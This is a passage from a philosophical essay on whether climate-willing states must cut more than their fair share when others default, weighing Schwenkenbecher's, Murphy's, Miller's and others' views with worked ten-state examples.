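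Part of the reason may be how governments wrote the conditions. Each of these states was waiting for a comprehensive agreement, which it could not get without the others. One country's cuts were therefore less likely to prompt others than Schwenkenbecher suggests. She argues that since many pledges depended on other countries' commitments, any important country that made large cuts would raise the chance that others adopted their higher targets. If Norway had cut its emissions by 40% on its own, it might have improved the mood of the negotiations, but it would not have met Australia's condition, Japan's, or any other state's.

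A better design would attach the condition to smaller steps and leave the fair share out of it. In the example, a willing state could cut its 10 units regardless and promise one more unit for every 5 that the defaulters cut. A defaulter would then know exactly what its own effort would bring about, and if it did nothing, the world would still have the 10 units. (Some pledges under the Paris Agreement also carry conditions, though these often concern financial help.)

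### When a lone effort is useless

A state might also do less because it believes that its cuts would achieve nothing unless other states cut too. Schwenkenbecher gives the example of a heavy wardrobe that takes four people to lift. If only three turn up, and they know that they cannot lift it, there is no point in any of them trying. In that case, the fourth person's absence does release the other three from lifting.

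She replies that emission cuts have no such threshold, so each one does some good by itself. A willing state can also help indirectly, by developing technology that others will use, reassuring hesitant governments, or showing that a modern economy can run on little carbon. The size of these indirect effects is an empirical question, but her answer to the wardrobe example does not depend on them.

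A state's cuts can lower the risk of crossing a tipping point even when other states fail to make theirs, because no one knows where the tipping point is. If an ice sheet were known to collapse once emissions passed a certain total, and the defaulting states were going to push emissions past that total anyway, the willing states' cuts could not save it. But suppose the tipping point lies somewhere within the next 100 units of emissions, with every position equally likely, and the world is on course to emit 70 of them. The chance of crossing it is 70%, and a state that cuts its emissions by 10 units lowers that chance to 60%. The harms that increase steadily with warming give each state another reason to cut.

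Shue argues in a 2015 article that, under this sort of uncertainty, a society ought to act promptly when the possible losses are massive, when scientists understand how the losses would come about and can see the conditions for them building up, and when prevention does not cost too much. The society does not need a precise probability, since an unknown probability is not necessarily a small one. The third condition keeps the argument from demanding any sacrifice, however large, for a slightly lower risk.

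Some climate projects resemble the wardrobe. A power line between two countries is useless if only one of them builds its half, so a government whose neighbour has pulled out may abandon the line. But it must still cut its full 10 units if it can make up the lost cuts another way, such as with batteries or wind farms at home. Schwenkenbecher treats the wardrobe similarly. If it has fallen on someone, the three people present have no duty to lift their corners, but they still have a duty to get the person out somehow. If a country's cuts had no significant effect, she allows that it might be right for the country to spend its money only on adaptation, but it would still have to spend the money.

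## The argument that willing states must do more than their share

A willing state that cuts its full 10 units has done what it would have owed if every state had acted. Schwenkenbecher argues that it must nevertheless do more when others default. Hardly anyone disputes this where the extra effort is small and the gain is large. The emissions gap is a harder case, because deep cuts are expensive and no single state can be sure of closing the gap. Her argument therefore relies on how bad the outcome would be and on the fact that nobody could put it right afterwards. It goes roughly like this:

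1. If nobody makes the missing cuts, future people will suffer a grave injustice.
2. Nobody will be able to undo that loss later.
3. Extra cuts by a capable state reduce the loss, even if the defaulters still do nothing.
4. A capable state can make some extra cuts at a cost within its capacity.
5. An agent that can reduce a grave and irreversible injustice at a cost within its capacity ought to do so, even if the work was originally someone else's.
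6. So capable states must take up some of the slack.

The fifth step is implicit in her paper. It is important because someone could accept the first four steps and still say that only the defaulters are responsible for the cuts they fail to make.

### Testing the claims about climate change

Schwenkenbecher calls the failure to make the cuts an injustice because it would violate people's rights and expose them to avoidable harm. The poorest, who did least to cause the problem, would suffer most. One difficulty for this view is the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Climate policy affects where people work, how they travel and whom they meet, so it also affects which children are born. A woman living in Dhaka in 2150, after a century of high emissions, would probably never have existed if governments had made deep cuts in 2013. If her life is worth living,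 it is hard to say that the emissions made her worse off.

Schwenkenbecher sets this problem aside and quotes Shue's view that we have the same responsibilities to future people whoever they turn out to be. That seems right, but it mostly states the opposite position without defending it. An appeal to rights is more promising. In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) argue that the human rights violations that dangerous climate change would bring are a reason to take up the slack. Arguably, a policy can violate someone's right to safe water even if she would not have existed without that policy. Many of the victims are also already alive. The Grantham Institute's *Who is responsible for overshooting the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C warming limit* (2025) compares how many more years of extreme heat people born between 1960 and 2020 will live through under current policies and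 pledges. No policy can change who those people are, and the youngest of them will be 80 in 2100.

Schwenkenbecher thinks irreversibility matters because it limits what willing states can do. If defaulting states could make up for the loss later, willing states could concentrate on getting them to do so. If the loss is irreversible, willing states can only make the missing cuts themselves or leave them unmade. She points out that spending on adaptation helps people cope with storms but does not stop the storms, and that a coal plant built during the delay will probably run for decades.

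Bourban argues in *Overshoot and Recover?* that taking the excess carbon out of the air later would not fully make up for missed cuts. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide lowers the concentration in the air by less than emitting a tonne raises it. Carbon stored in a forest can escape again in a fire, and warming in the meantime can thaw permafrost, which releases more gas. Some scenarios that keep warming to 2°C also depend on removal at a daunting scale. They assume that power plants burning plant matter and burying the carbon will remove up to 780 billion tonnes this century, six times the remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of 1.5°C. Calling a missed cut "irreversible" is therefore a little too strong, but reversing it would at least be expensive, and nobody can promise that this will happen.

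Extra cuts do some good even if no other state joins in, because they don't have to reach a threshold before they help. But they might achieve little if other states respond by cutting less. Chahboun's *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory* compares taking up the slack to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If everyone knows that one driver will swerve, the other has no reason to. Whether governments behave like this is an empirical question, and the response would have to be large to defeat the argument. If the seven willing states cut 21 extra units and the others cut 5 fewer, total cuts still rise by 16.

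Cutting emissions can also be expensive. Wind farms, electric cars and efficient buildings need a lot of money at the start, and a carbon tax can make exports less competitive. Schwenkenbecher cites a plan that put the cost of converting Australia's power stations and other stationary energy use at about 3% of GDP for ten years. She contrasts this with the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate that avoiding the worst of climate change would cost about 1% of world GDP a year, while inaction would cost at least 5%. But Stern's figures are for the whole world. A state that pays for extra cuts gets only a small part of the benefit, so the cuts may still be expensive for that state.

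Her better reply is that all states have to bring their emissions close to zero eventually. A state that takes up the slack might close its coal plants in 2032 instead of 2040, so the only extra cost is that of going faster, though this can be substantial. Bourban reports estimates that keeping warming below 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would reduce world GDP by 0.5% to 4.8%, compared with exceeding the limit and returning to it by 2100, although the world would recover the loss in the second half of the century. The reply also no longer applies once a state has almost no emissions of its own left, because it then has to pay for cuts abroad or for carbon removal, which it might never have had to do otherwise.

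A willing state may also have selfish reasons to do more. Burkett (2025), in *The Paris Agreement and Taking Up the Slack*, imagines five students who will get a single grade for a joint project. One has done nothing by the night before the deadline, and the other four can finish his part or fail with him. It is in their own interest to do the extra work, even if they have no moral duty to do it.

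Self-interest gives a state less reason to make extra cuts alone than as part of a group. Suppose each unit of cuts costs the state that makes it $1 billion and brings the ten states $5 billion in benefits, divided equally. A state that cuts one unit alone gets back $0.5 billion, so it loses $0.5 billion. If the seven willing states agree to cut one extra unit each, each pays $1 billion and gets $3.5 billion. Self-interest therefore supports a pact among the willing states, but each would gain even more by breaking the pact while the other six kept it. Condemning a state that did so would require a moral reason.

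### The adult who stays at the pond

The usual moral reason comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, which resembles Shue's case of the two drowning children. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe a version in which ten adults stand beside a pond where ten children are drowning. Any one adult could save every child, but a fair division would have each adult save one. If nine adults leave, hardly anyone thinks the tenth may save only one child and go home.

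If the nine wanted to help but a fallen tree blocked their way to the water, the tenth adult would have to save all the children she could. It is hard to see why she should have to save fewer if the nine were callous instead of unlucky. On what Kugelberg and Stemplowska call the makes-no-difference view, noncompliance matters only because it changes what the remaining agents can achieve and how much they must sacrifice.

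People with different moral theories can accept this. A consequentialist, who thinks we should always bring about the best outcome, will count the rescuer's effort as part of the outcome. It may be more tiring for one person to save ten children than for ten people to save one each, but it is much better than letting nine drown. Someone who thinks morality lets us refuse very large sacrifices can also agree, as long as the swim is not too dangerous.

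Kugelberg and Stemplowska add the example of ten hospital patients with rabies. Five have it because someone deliberately set a sick dog on them, and the other five ran into an infected dog by accident. The first five have a grievance that the others lack, and the attacker may owe them compensation. But it would be odd for a doctor to treat either group first because of this.

We can apply the same test to the ten states. Suppose three of them fail to cut their combined 30 units because an earthquake has destroyed their economies. Many people would say that the other seven should cut more, if they can afford it. Someone who agrees might still think the seven may stop at 10 units each if the three refuse to cut. That person has to explain why people who lose their harvests should get less protection when the cause is a refusal rather than an earthquake.

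Cutting emissions differs from rescuing children in several ways, some of which weaken the comparison. The rescuer is finished after one afternoon, but a willing state will face more slack next year and probably the year after. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) describes an actual rescue effort that suggests how much this matters. In 2013 a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off the island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy sent its navy to search for people in danger at sea, but after a year the cost led it to ask the rest of the European Union for help. The union's border agency replaced the programme with one that critics accused of putting border control before rescue.

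Schwenkenbecher calls the emissions gap a type of emergency because time to prevent the worst harm is running out. That was more convincing in 2013 than it is now, after the gap has persisted for years. The long duration doesn't cancel the duty, but it means we should judge the burden over decades rather than year by year.

A rescuer also bears the burden herself, whereas a government passes the cost of emission cuts on to its citizens, some of whom can barely afford to heat their homes. So a rich state's capacity depends partly on whether it can place that cost on people who can afford it.

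One difference, however, strengthens the argument. Most rich states helped to cause the warming, while the adults at the pond did not push the children in. Shue relies on the duty not to harm, which is usually thought stricter than a duty to help. But once a state has stopped its own excessive emissions, any further duty has to come from the harm it did earlier or from a duty to help, like the rescuer's.

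### What rescuers owe to victims and to each other

The adult who saves all ten children can fairly complain about the nine adults who left. Anja Karnein, whose work Shue drew on for the example of the $10 debt, argues that this complaint does not affect what the rescuer owes the children, because an agent's duties to third parties are separate from its relations with those who share those duties. Finley agrees with Karnein and distinguishes two complaints against someone who walks away. A child can complain that he did not do his duty to her, and the remaining rescuer can complain that he left her with his work. The rescuer's complaint may entitle her to compensation from him.

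Schwenkenbecher, by contrast, weighs unfairness against other considerations and thinks that the injustice to victims usually outweighs it. Her view and Karnein's support the same conclusion in most cases, but they differ near the limit of what states can reasonably be required to do. Suppose 14 units is the most that each of the seven states could reasonably be required to cut after an earthquake. If unfairness has weight, they might have to cut only 12 after a refusal. On Karnein's view they would have to cut 14 in both cases, because the burden on them and the need of the victims are the same.

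Karnein's view seems the better one for the pond, but it gives Schwenkenbecher's conclusion only limited support. It shows that unfairness among duty-bearers does not cancel a duty to third parties, but not that there was such a duty in the first place. This hardly matters at the pond, since everyone grants that a drowning child has a claim on anyone nearby who can help. But people dispute whether a farmer in 2070 has a claim on Germany for cuts that the United States failed to make. If she has a claim on Germany only for Germany's own excessive emissions, then Germany has no duty to her to make those cuts, whether or not making them would be unfair to Germany.

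States also find it harder than strangers at a pond to keep the two matters apart, because states will go on dealing with each other. Schwenkenbecher suggests several ways to make up for the unequal effort later. The defaulters could pay compensation or take over some of the willing states' adaptation costs. Willing states could also cut more slowly in future so that their total emissions stay the same. This last option only postpones the shortfall unless the defaulters then make the extra cuts themselves.

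Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, argues directly for a duty to do more than one's share, though her subject is refugees. She argues that when people are in dire need, solving their problem comes before dividing the work fairly. Fairness is a reason to choose one working solution over another, but not to choose one that fails. An agent may refuse to help only if the burden is unreasonable, and an otherwise acceptable burden does not become unreasonable just because someone else should have carried it.

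Stemplowska rejects limiting a duty to an initial fair share, arguing that nobody really thinks other people's wrongdoing leaves our duties unchanged. If we have a duty to help children who lost their parents to disease, we also have one to help children whose parents were murdered. Duties can also shrink, since if one adult at the pond quickly saves all ten children, the other nine adults no longer have to save one each. In both cases, what an agent must do depends on what remains to be done.

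Stemplowska does not think that every shared task creates a duty to take up the slack. If a lecturer fails to mark his exam scripts, she doubts that his colleagues have a duty to mark them, even though the department must get the marking done. Caney used almost the same example to explain what reallocating responsibility means. In her view, the example lacks what makes reallocation obligatory, because nobody's life or basic welfare depends on the scripts.

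Warming threatens people's lives and basic welfare, for example through famine, but it also does less serious damage, such as shortening the ski season. Stemplowska's argument covers only the first kind of harm. This limit hardly matters in practice, because a government can't choose which effects of a tonne of carbon dioxide it prevents. It is a more serious difficulty that people are also in dire need for other reasons. If need creates the duty, a state could also meet it by treating malaria, and a billion dollars might do more good there than in closing a coal plant early. The argument then shows that the state must do more for people in dire need, but not that it must always do so by cutting emissions. Stemplowska notes that problems like climate change may differ from refugee protection, because some need joint action and the solution may depend on who caused them.

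She also holds that others may enforce the duty, which leads to an odd result. Suppose the three defaulting states, which will certainly not cut anything themselves, put tariffs on the other seven until the seven take up the slack. Stemplowska's reasoning implies that the seven could demand compensation for both the extra cuts and the coercion. But if the tariffs were the only way to get the cuts made, the seven would not be permitted to resist them, because resisting would harm the victims. David Miller, by contrast, thinks there is a humanitarian reason to take up the slack but that nobody may force compliers to do it.

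### How much more

Schwenkenbecher concludes that a state's duty grows with its economic and technological capacity, but she gives no figure. Finley describes the limit a little more fully, saying that how much a rescuer must do depends on her abilities, how much need there is, the total burden she can reasonably bear, and how much others can be expected to do.

"Expected" here can mean either what states ought to do or what we predict they will do. The three defaulters ought to cut 10 units each, but we predict they will cut nothing. Their predicted failure increases the work facing the other seven without reducing what the three owe.

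We can apply this to the earlier case of ten states, where one of the seven willing states has become rich and a cyclone has left another poor. For illustration, we assume a ceiling for each state in the table, meaning the most it could cut before the cost became unreasonable.

| | Original share | Ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich state | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Each of the five others | 10 | 13 | +3 |
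| The poor state | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| All seven together | 70 | 91 | +21 |

If all seven willing states cut up to their ceilings, 9 units are still missing, and none of the seven is to blame for the shortfall. If one of the five middling states stops at 10 units, the shortfall grows to 12. That state has done its fair share, but on this account it wrongs the victims too, because it could have cut 3 more. If one defaulter cuts its 10 units after all, the total could reach 101. The others may then cut one unit less between them, and they can use fairness to decide which of them does.

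The poor state owes none of the slack and is excused from part of its own share. Schwenkenbecher reaches a similar conclusion about the slack because she addresses her argument only to "capable" states, which have the technology and economic power to reduce emissions substantially. But a state's ability to cut emissions can differ from its ability to pay for cuts. A rich country that already runs on hydropower has few emissions left to cut, while a middle-income country with many old coal plants may be able to make many cheap cuts but have little money to pay for them. Here too, the richer country can pay for cuts in the poorer one.

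Nobody has a good way of finding the ceilings on this duty. According to Pölzler (2011), in *Comment on Sabine Hohl and Dominic Roser*, Hohl and Roser themselves found it very hard to say where the duty stops without choosing an arbitrary point. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) makes this a criticism of the whole position and defends a version of Liam Murphy's view that agents owe only their fair shares, partly because fair shares supply a limit that defenders of slack-taking tend to omit. The criticism is fair, since a finance minister can learn very little from "within its capacity". But any duty to make a reasonable sacrifice to help others is vague in the same way, including the duty to rescue one child, and few people would give up that duty because of it.

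Pölzler doubts that the duty would matter much in practice. Few states meet their own duties and are also rich enough to take up the slack left by others, and those few would face an enormous shortfall. Pölzler notes that Norway, Canada, Australia and several others were badly missing the emission targets that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set for rich countries.

Pölzler adds that a noncomplier cannot, by definition, have a duty to take up the slack. That would let a rich state escape the extra cuts by failing to do its ordinary share. A better view is that a capable state must make cuts up to its ceiling, whatever it has done so far. On that view, if the rich state in the table cut nothing, it would fall short by 20 units, not just 10. Pölzler's point about numbers still bears on how much slack willing states would actually take up, but it doesn't reduce what the unwilling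 ones owe.

Pölzler's point about competing goals seems stronger. States also have to deal with poverty, disease and discrimination, and he thinks no state could be required to spend 80% or 90% of the resources it has for moral purposes on climate change while neglecting people who are suffering now. The ceiling therefore has to cover everything a state does for others. The amount Germany could be required to spend on climate change might fall during a pandemic, even if Germany were as rich as before.

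Pölzler also considers the view that morality can ask only for what agents have at least some motivation to do. He suspects that almost no state wants to take up the slack, so on that view there may be no duty to do so. He does not endorse the view, and a good reason to reject it is that it would also release the three defaulters from their original 10 units if they had no motivation to do their share.

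### After 1.5°C

When Schwenkenbecher wrote, governments could still hope to close the gap by 2020 and stay below 2°C. The Paris Agreement's lower limit of 1.5°C is now out of reach. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a report on overshoot. It finds that warming will exceed 1.5°C within the next few years, according to Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Approaching 1.5°C from above*.

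This does not weaken her argument, because 1.6°C is less harmful than 1.7°C, so there are always more people to protect. The pond case is different, since jumping in is pointless after the children have drowned. The UN report finds that no scenario above 1.5°C is harmless and that food production could fall by up to 14%. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ conclude that overshoot requires New Zealand to do more.

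Bourban states the duty in a way that suits the new situation, saying that the world should avoid an overshoot or at least keep it as small as possible. This changes the ten-state example. When the task was 100 units, the slack was 30 units and a willing state could know when the work was finished. If the task is to keep the overshoot as small as possible, there is no total at which the work is finished, and only the cost limits a willing state's duty. So the vagueness of the ceiling is a bigger problem than it was in 2013.

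Someone will also have to remove carbon from the air if temperatures are to come back down. *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility* (Pelz, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of which regions are responsible for the overshoot. The Grantham Institute expresses the resulting obligations as the amount of carbon per person that each region would have to remove every year between 2025 and 2100.

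States can default on these obligations too. A willing state that had removed its own share would again have to decide whether to do other states' work. The case for stepping in would be weaker than it is for missed cuts, because a state that fails to remove a tonne in 2050 can still remove one in 2080, which leaves somewhat more time to press the defaulters. Some case would remain, because the later removal would not help people harmed by the additional heat in the thirty years between.

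## Whether asking for more than a fair share is unfair

If a government must do more than its fair share, there is a limit to how much more, but nobody knows where it is. The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks stopping at a fair share is permissible, though his *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) is about helping strangers rather than climate change. His opponents think each of us must do as much good as we can, which would require a well-paid lawyer to give money away until another gift hurt her as much as it helped anyone else. The usual objection is that this asks too much, but Murphy thinks the real problem is that it is unfair to the few who comply. If everyone who could afford to help did so, nobody would have to give very much. The burden becomes crushing because most people give nothing and leave their part to those few.

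### Murphy's cap

Murphy therefore caps what morality can require with his compliance condition. *Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni 2012) sets out three steps for applying it. An agent imagines that everyone complies, works out how well off she would then be, and looks for the action that does the most good in the real world without leaving her worse off than that. In the ten-state example, each state would cut 10 units under full compliance, so morality can require no more than 10 units of a willing state, whether three states default or nine. A state that stops there does nothing wrong, though cutting 14.3 units would be admirable.

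The cap applies to how much a state sacrifices rather than how many units it cuts. If solar panels became cheaper because the three defaulters weren't buying any, and a willing state could cut 12 units for the price of 10, it would have to cut 12. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about two children in a pond. You ruin your shoes by wading in for the first child, as you would have done under full compliance. If you can then reach the second child without further sacrifice, Murphy's condition requires you to save her too. But if reaching her would also ruin your watch, the condition lets you leave her. DiGiovanni thinks a child's life is plainly worth more than a watch, and so rejects the cap.

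How one measures the sacrifice also matters. In a formula that Schwenkenbecher quotes, Murphy compares an agent's well-being with what it would be under full compliance. That works for the lawyer, who gains nothing from other people's gifts, but states do gain from each other's cuts. On the earlier figures, a unit costs the state that cuts it $1 billion and brings each of the ten states $0.5 billion. Under full compliance, every state pays $10 billion and receives $50 billion, a net gain of $40 billion. If three states default, a willing state that cut nothing would gain only $30 billion from the other six. It would already be worse off than under full compliance, so the formula, read literally, would not require it to cut anything. The compliance condition avoids this odd result because it compares what morality *demands* of the agent in the two situations, which keeps the figure at 10.

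Murphy accepts most of what his view implies about the pond. He says that if one of two adults walks away, the other has no duty to save the second child. He suggests that we recoil from someone who leaves the child because such indifference shows an appalling character, not because the act is terribly wrong. This explanation does not fit states well, since people who think Germany should cut more when others default are hardly judging Germany's character. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Murphy also allows that his principle may not apply in some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. The emissions gap has persisted for years, so this exception probably does not cover it.

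A more basic reply is that noncompliance is also unfair to the people harmed by warming. Chappell (2008), in *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities*, points out that people in need should not have to suffer for others' moral failings either, and that they would suffer far more than the compliers. Either seven states cut 4.3 extra units each, or people exposed to the warming bear the damage from all 30. An impartial and benevolent observer would choose the extra cuts. Murphy could answer that he is only saying what we can require of someone who has done her part, not ranking outcomes. But he justifies the cap by arguing that noncompliance treats compliers unfairly, and it is hard to see why unfairness to them should count if unfairness to the victims does not.

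A reader of Chappell's post adds a case in which the cap falls to zero. Under full compliance, Hitler would have given up his plans, and ordinary Germans would not have had to risk anything to stop the Holocaust. Murphy's view therefore seems to imply that they had no duty to risk anything, which few people believe. The same difficulty arises whenever wrongdoing creates the task. If a state with no need for more electricity built fifty coal plants out of spite, the other states' share of preventing the damage under full compliance would be zero, because the plants would not have been built.

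### When the count starts

Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that Murphy has to pick a moment to divide the task and then keep each share fixed. If adults arrive at the pond one by one, the first at 10.05 and the next twenty seconds later, no moment is the obvious choice. The same goes for emissions, since a division made in 1990 would give different shares from one made today.

Murphy's wording suggests a partial answer. The compliance condition, as DiGiovanni quotes it, refers to what an agent would have to do under full compliance "from now on". This seems to allow the shares to be worked out anew at any time, with past failures treated as part of the situation that everyone now faces. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think Murphy would refuse to recalculate the shares when people walk away, but that is different from recalculating them for work left over from the past.

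Doing so has a surprising effect if the task recurs. Suppose the ten states must cut 100 units every year, the same three always default, and states can make up this year's missing units next year. Each January, the states divide the new 100 units and any still missing equally among all ten.

| Year | Task, including leftover | Share of each of the ten states | Cut by the seven willing states | Left over |
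|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 130 | 13 | 91 | 39 |
| 3 | 139 | 13.9 | 97.3 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 141.7 | 14.2 | 99.2 | 42.5 |

The share keeps rising towards 14.3 units, the amount each willing state would have to cut if it took up all the slack. After a few years, Murphy's cap would therefore reach the figure it was meant to rule out. The world would also stay about 43 units behind.

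Murphy could avoid this by assigning the leftover cuts to the states that failed to make them. Full compliance in year 2 would then require 20 units from each defaulter, and the willing states would stay at 10. This seems reasonable, but it makes the cap depend on a view about who remains responsible for undone work. The political theorist David Miller offers such a view, which the compliance condition does not supply.

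### Miller on who remains responsible

Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, argues that if states have agreed on fair targets and some miss theirs, the others may not do less than their own targets require. If compliers only had to match the average effort, the average would fall as they reduced their effort. For example, if seven states make 10 units of effort and three make none, the average is 7. Once the seven drop to 7, the average becomes 4.9, then 3.4, and it keeps falling towards zero. Miller accepts that a state may sometimes bluff that it will act only if others do, but if the bluff fails, it must still meet its full target.

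Miller also argues that states generally have no duty to exceed their targets. One reason is empirical: their extra effort may encourage defaulters to do even less. The other is that it is unfair to ask one party to do more than its share of a common task. The unfairness is especially clear on his own account of fair shares, the principle of *equal sacrifice*. Under this principle, societies with endemic poverty need not cut emissions at all, and every other society bears the same cost per person, measured in economic growth forgone. If that cost is $300 a person and Americans refuse to pay it, the principle gives no reason why Germans should pay $400.

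Miller makes an exception if the world is clearly and rapidly approaching a tipping point and only further cuts could stop it from crossing. Fairness between states might then give way. In 2008 he said that whether the world was in that position was deeply contested. The exception looks more important now that warming is about to pass 1.5°C, but it still requires the danger to be clear, and nobody knows where the tipping points are. A government that waited for clear evidence could act too late. If a substantial risk is enough, the exception might cover most of what Schwenkenbecher wants.

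Miller's main reason for stopping at the target is that a state that meets it can say that its remaining emissions are not wrongful and that the defaulters alone are responsible for the harm from excess emissions. In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) raises the same question about other shared tasks, such as keeping to fishing quotas that would preserve the stock if every country complied. If one country's fleet takes twice its quota, the countries that kept to theirs can fairly say that they did not deplete the fish.

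Kugelberg and Stemplowska report Miller's further argument that noncompliers, unlike a fallen tree, are moral agents, and that we ignore their responsibility if we hand their burden to someone else. They reply that people don't usually refuse to help the victims of wrongdoing just because the wrongdoer is responsible.

Miller partly agrees, because he accepts a *humanitarian* obligation to take up the slack, though not one that others may enforce. In the 2008 lectures he adds that nobody could criticise states for stopping at their targets in the way one can criticise defaulters.

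Miller's distinction between excess and permitted emissions also affects Schwenkenbecher's other reply to Murphy. She argues that Murphy's cap limits duties of beneficence, whereas cutting emissions falls under the stricter duty not to harm. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Murphy himself treats not harming as a duty that each person has individually. So a state cannot use his cap to defend its own excess emissions. But if Miller is right, a state that has cut its full 10 units has no excess emissions left. A duty to cut more then looks like beneficence again, and the cap would apply. Schwenkenbecher's reply therefore works against a state that stops at 5 units but is much weaker against one that stops at 10. The second state might still have to make up for its past emissions, but then its fair share was arguably more than 10 to begin with.

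### Whether anyone may compel a state to do more

If Miller is right, the seven willing states may put pressure on the three defaulters, but nobody may force the seven to cut more than 10 units each. He thinks monitoring and publicity can make a climate agreement work without a world government, and that compliant states may reasonably make trade agreements conditional on other states' meeting their targets. On his view, the seven may put a tariff on a defaulter's steel until it cuts its 10 units, but six of them may not use the same tariff against the seventh for stopping at 10 while they each cut 15.

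On Stemplowska's view, described earlier, other states could impose the tariff if the extra cuts were not unreasonably costly and the tariff was needed to secure them. The two positions disagree more about what others may do to a government that declines to make the extra cuts than about what a good government would do.

Compulsion looks different inside a state, because governments compel their own taxpayers whenever they spend money. Parliaments already fund famine relief abroad, which many voters regard as humanitarian. Miller leaves it to each country to decide how to spread climate costs among its citizens, ideally after democratic debate. A vote by the German parliament to take up some of the slack and tax Germans for it would fit his view. If the parliament voted against doing so, other countries could complain but not retaliate.

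The earthquake example from the previous section is difficult for Miller. Suppose justice requires the seven states to cover for three that an earthquake has ruined. A farmer whose harvest is at stake could then claim those cuts as a matter of justice, but if the three states had refused to make their cuts, she would have to rely on the humanity of the seven. Miller's best answer is probably that an earthquake changes the fair shares, so that the ruined states owe nothing and each of the others owes 14.3 units from the start, whereas a refusal doesn't change them. This answer is consistent, but it gives the farmer a weaker claim to protection from wrongdoing than from bad luck.

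### Two complaints about unfairness

A finance minister might object to paying for other states' cuts because the country would end up worse off than the states that failed to make them, or because the cost should never have been its own. Hohl and Roser separate these two complaints, which Schwenkenbecher also discusses.

The complaint about ending up worse off than the defaulters would excuse too much. A state that cuts its 10 units has already done 10 units more than a state that cuts nothing. If that gap were reason enough to stop, it would also be a reason not to cut the first unit, and every state could default as soon as one did. Miller rejects the complaint too. It could be limited to gaps larger than 10 units, so that a gap of 14.3 would count, but the only obvious reason for that limit is that the first 10 units were the state's own job, which is the basis of the other complaint.

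The complaint about bearing someone else's burden avoids this problem because it applies only beyond the tenth unit. Hohl and Roser agree that taking up the slack is unfair in this way, but they deny that the unfairness cancels the duty to do it.

Murphy himself doubts that this is unfair in the usual sense. A principle that tells everyone to take up the slack gives everyone the same instruction, so he thinks "no standard issue of fairness can arise". Horton (2011) quotes and disputes this line in *Fairness and Fair Shares*. Horton imagines a prisoner, Jake, who works extra hours for a month in return for extra rations. The warden then says that Jake must work another month to get them, and that he treats all the prisoners this way. Jake has still been cheated, because treating everyone alike does not excuse treating them all badly. Horton thinks a principle that requires compliers to do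 other people's work is unfair for a similar reason, since everyone who *should* contribute to a common task ought to share its burdens, not only those who do.

But considerations of fairness can be weak or strong, and Horton concludes that Murphy should not have treated this one as an absolute limit. The objection is weak when the extra burden is small and a life is at stake, but it might be decisive when the extra burden is very large. A willing state would have a weak objection to cutting an eleventh unit and a strong one to cutting all 100 units alone.

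Finley agrees that the result is unfair but blames the defaulters, not the principle. Horton's own example seems to support this, since Jake's complaint is against the warden, who changed the terms and stands to gain. No one plays the warden's role when a state is morally required to protect people from warming. The three defaulters created the extra work and profit from it, so the seven should address their complaint to them.

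### What defaulters owe those who step in

Finley calls what the defaulters do *burden dumping*, a second wrong on top of the one they do to the victims. A defaulter still wrongs the willing states even if those states make all the missing cuts and nobody suffers extra warming.

A defaulting state might reply that doing its share would not have reduced anyone else's burden. Finley tests this reply with a case in which six children are drowning and three swimmers can each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones points out that, given Smith's refusal, the first swimmer would still have had to save three even if Jones had saved the other three. Smith can say the same. Finley answers that a person shares the blame if she had a fair opportunity to do her part and her failure, together with similar failures by others, was enough to create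 the extra burden. By this test, Smith and Jones share the blame.

States could also make Jones's excuse. In the earlier example with ceilings, the seven willing states cut 91 units in total, the most they could reasonably do. If one defaulter had cut 9 units, the total would have reached 100, but the seven would still have had to cut 91. On Finley's account, the three defaulters must answer for their combined effect. If all three had cut their 10 units each, the seven would have needed to cut only 70, so the defaulters together dumped 21 units on them, or 7 per defaulter.

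The fair opportunity condition also explains why whether a state owes compensation depends on whether it refused to make its cuts or was prevented by something like an earthquake. A state that could not cut its 10 units because its economy was in ruins has not unfairly shifted its burden to others and owes no compensation, but a state that refused to cut them does owe it.

The simplest compensation would leave each state with the burden it would have had under full compliance. If every unit costs $1 billion, the seven states spend $30 billion on the slack. Each of the three defaulters saved $10 billion by doing nothing, and if each pays that amount to the seven, all ten states will have spent $10 billion each. But costs usually rise as a state cuts deeper. If the extra units cost $1.5 billion each, the seven spend $45 billion on them, while the defaulters saved only $30 billion. Charging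 the defaulters the full cost seems right, because their refusal made the work more expensive and because default would otherwise amount to an interest-free loan.

### Whether willing states could collect

Schwenkenbecher thinks that defaulters acquire a duty to restore fairness later, and she admits that willing states may never recover their costs. In her view, that risk affects how much a state can do now, but the state still has a duty to do what it can. For instance, a state that expects repayment could borrow and cut 14 units, while one that expects nothing back might be able to cut only 12.

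She adds that powerful states can recover their costs more easily and so have less excuse for refusing. This is true, but it also makes compensation depend on bargaining power. The European Union might get compensation from a small defaulter that exports mostly to it, but Norway would struggle to get any from the United States.

Miller's trade conditions could put pressure on defaulting states. A tariff on a defaulter's goods would raise revenue that the willing states could count as compensation, though their own consumers would pay part of it through higher prices. Finley suggests pressure from inside the defaulting state. He notes that American citizens are better placed than foreigners to change American policy, and that they too can complain of unfairness when their government's inaction leaves them to organise emission cuts themselves.

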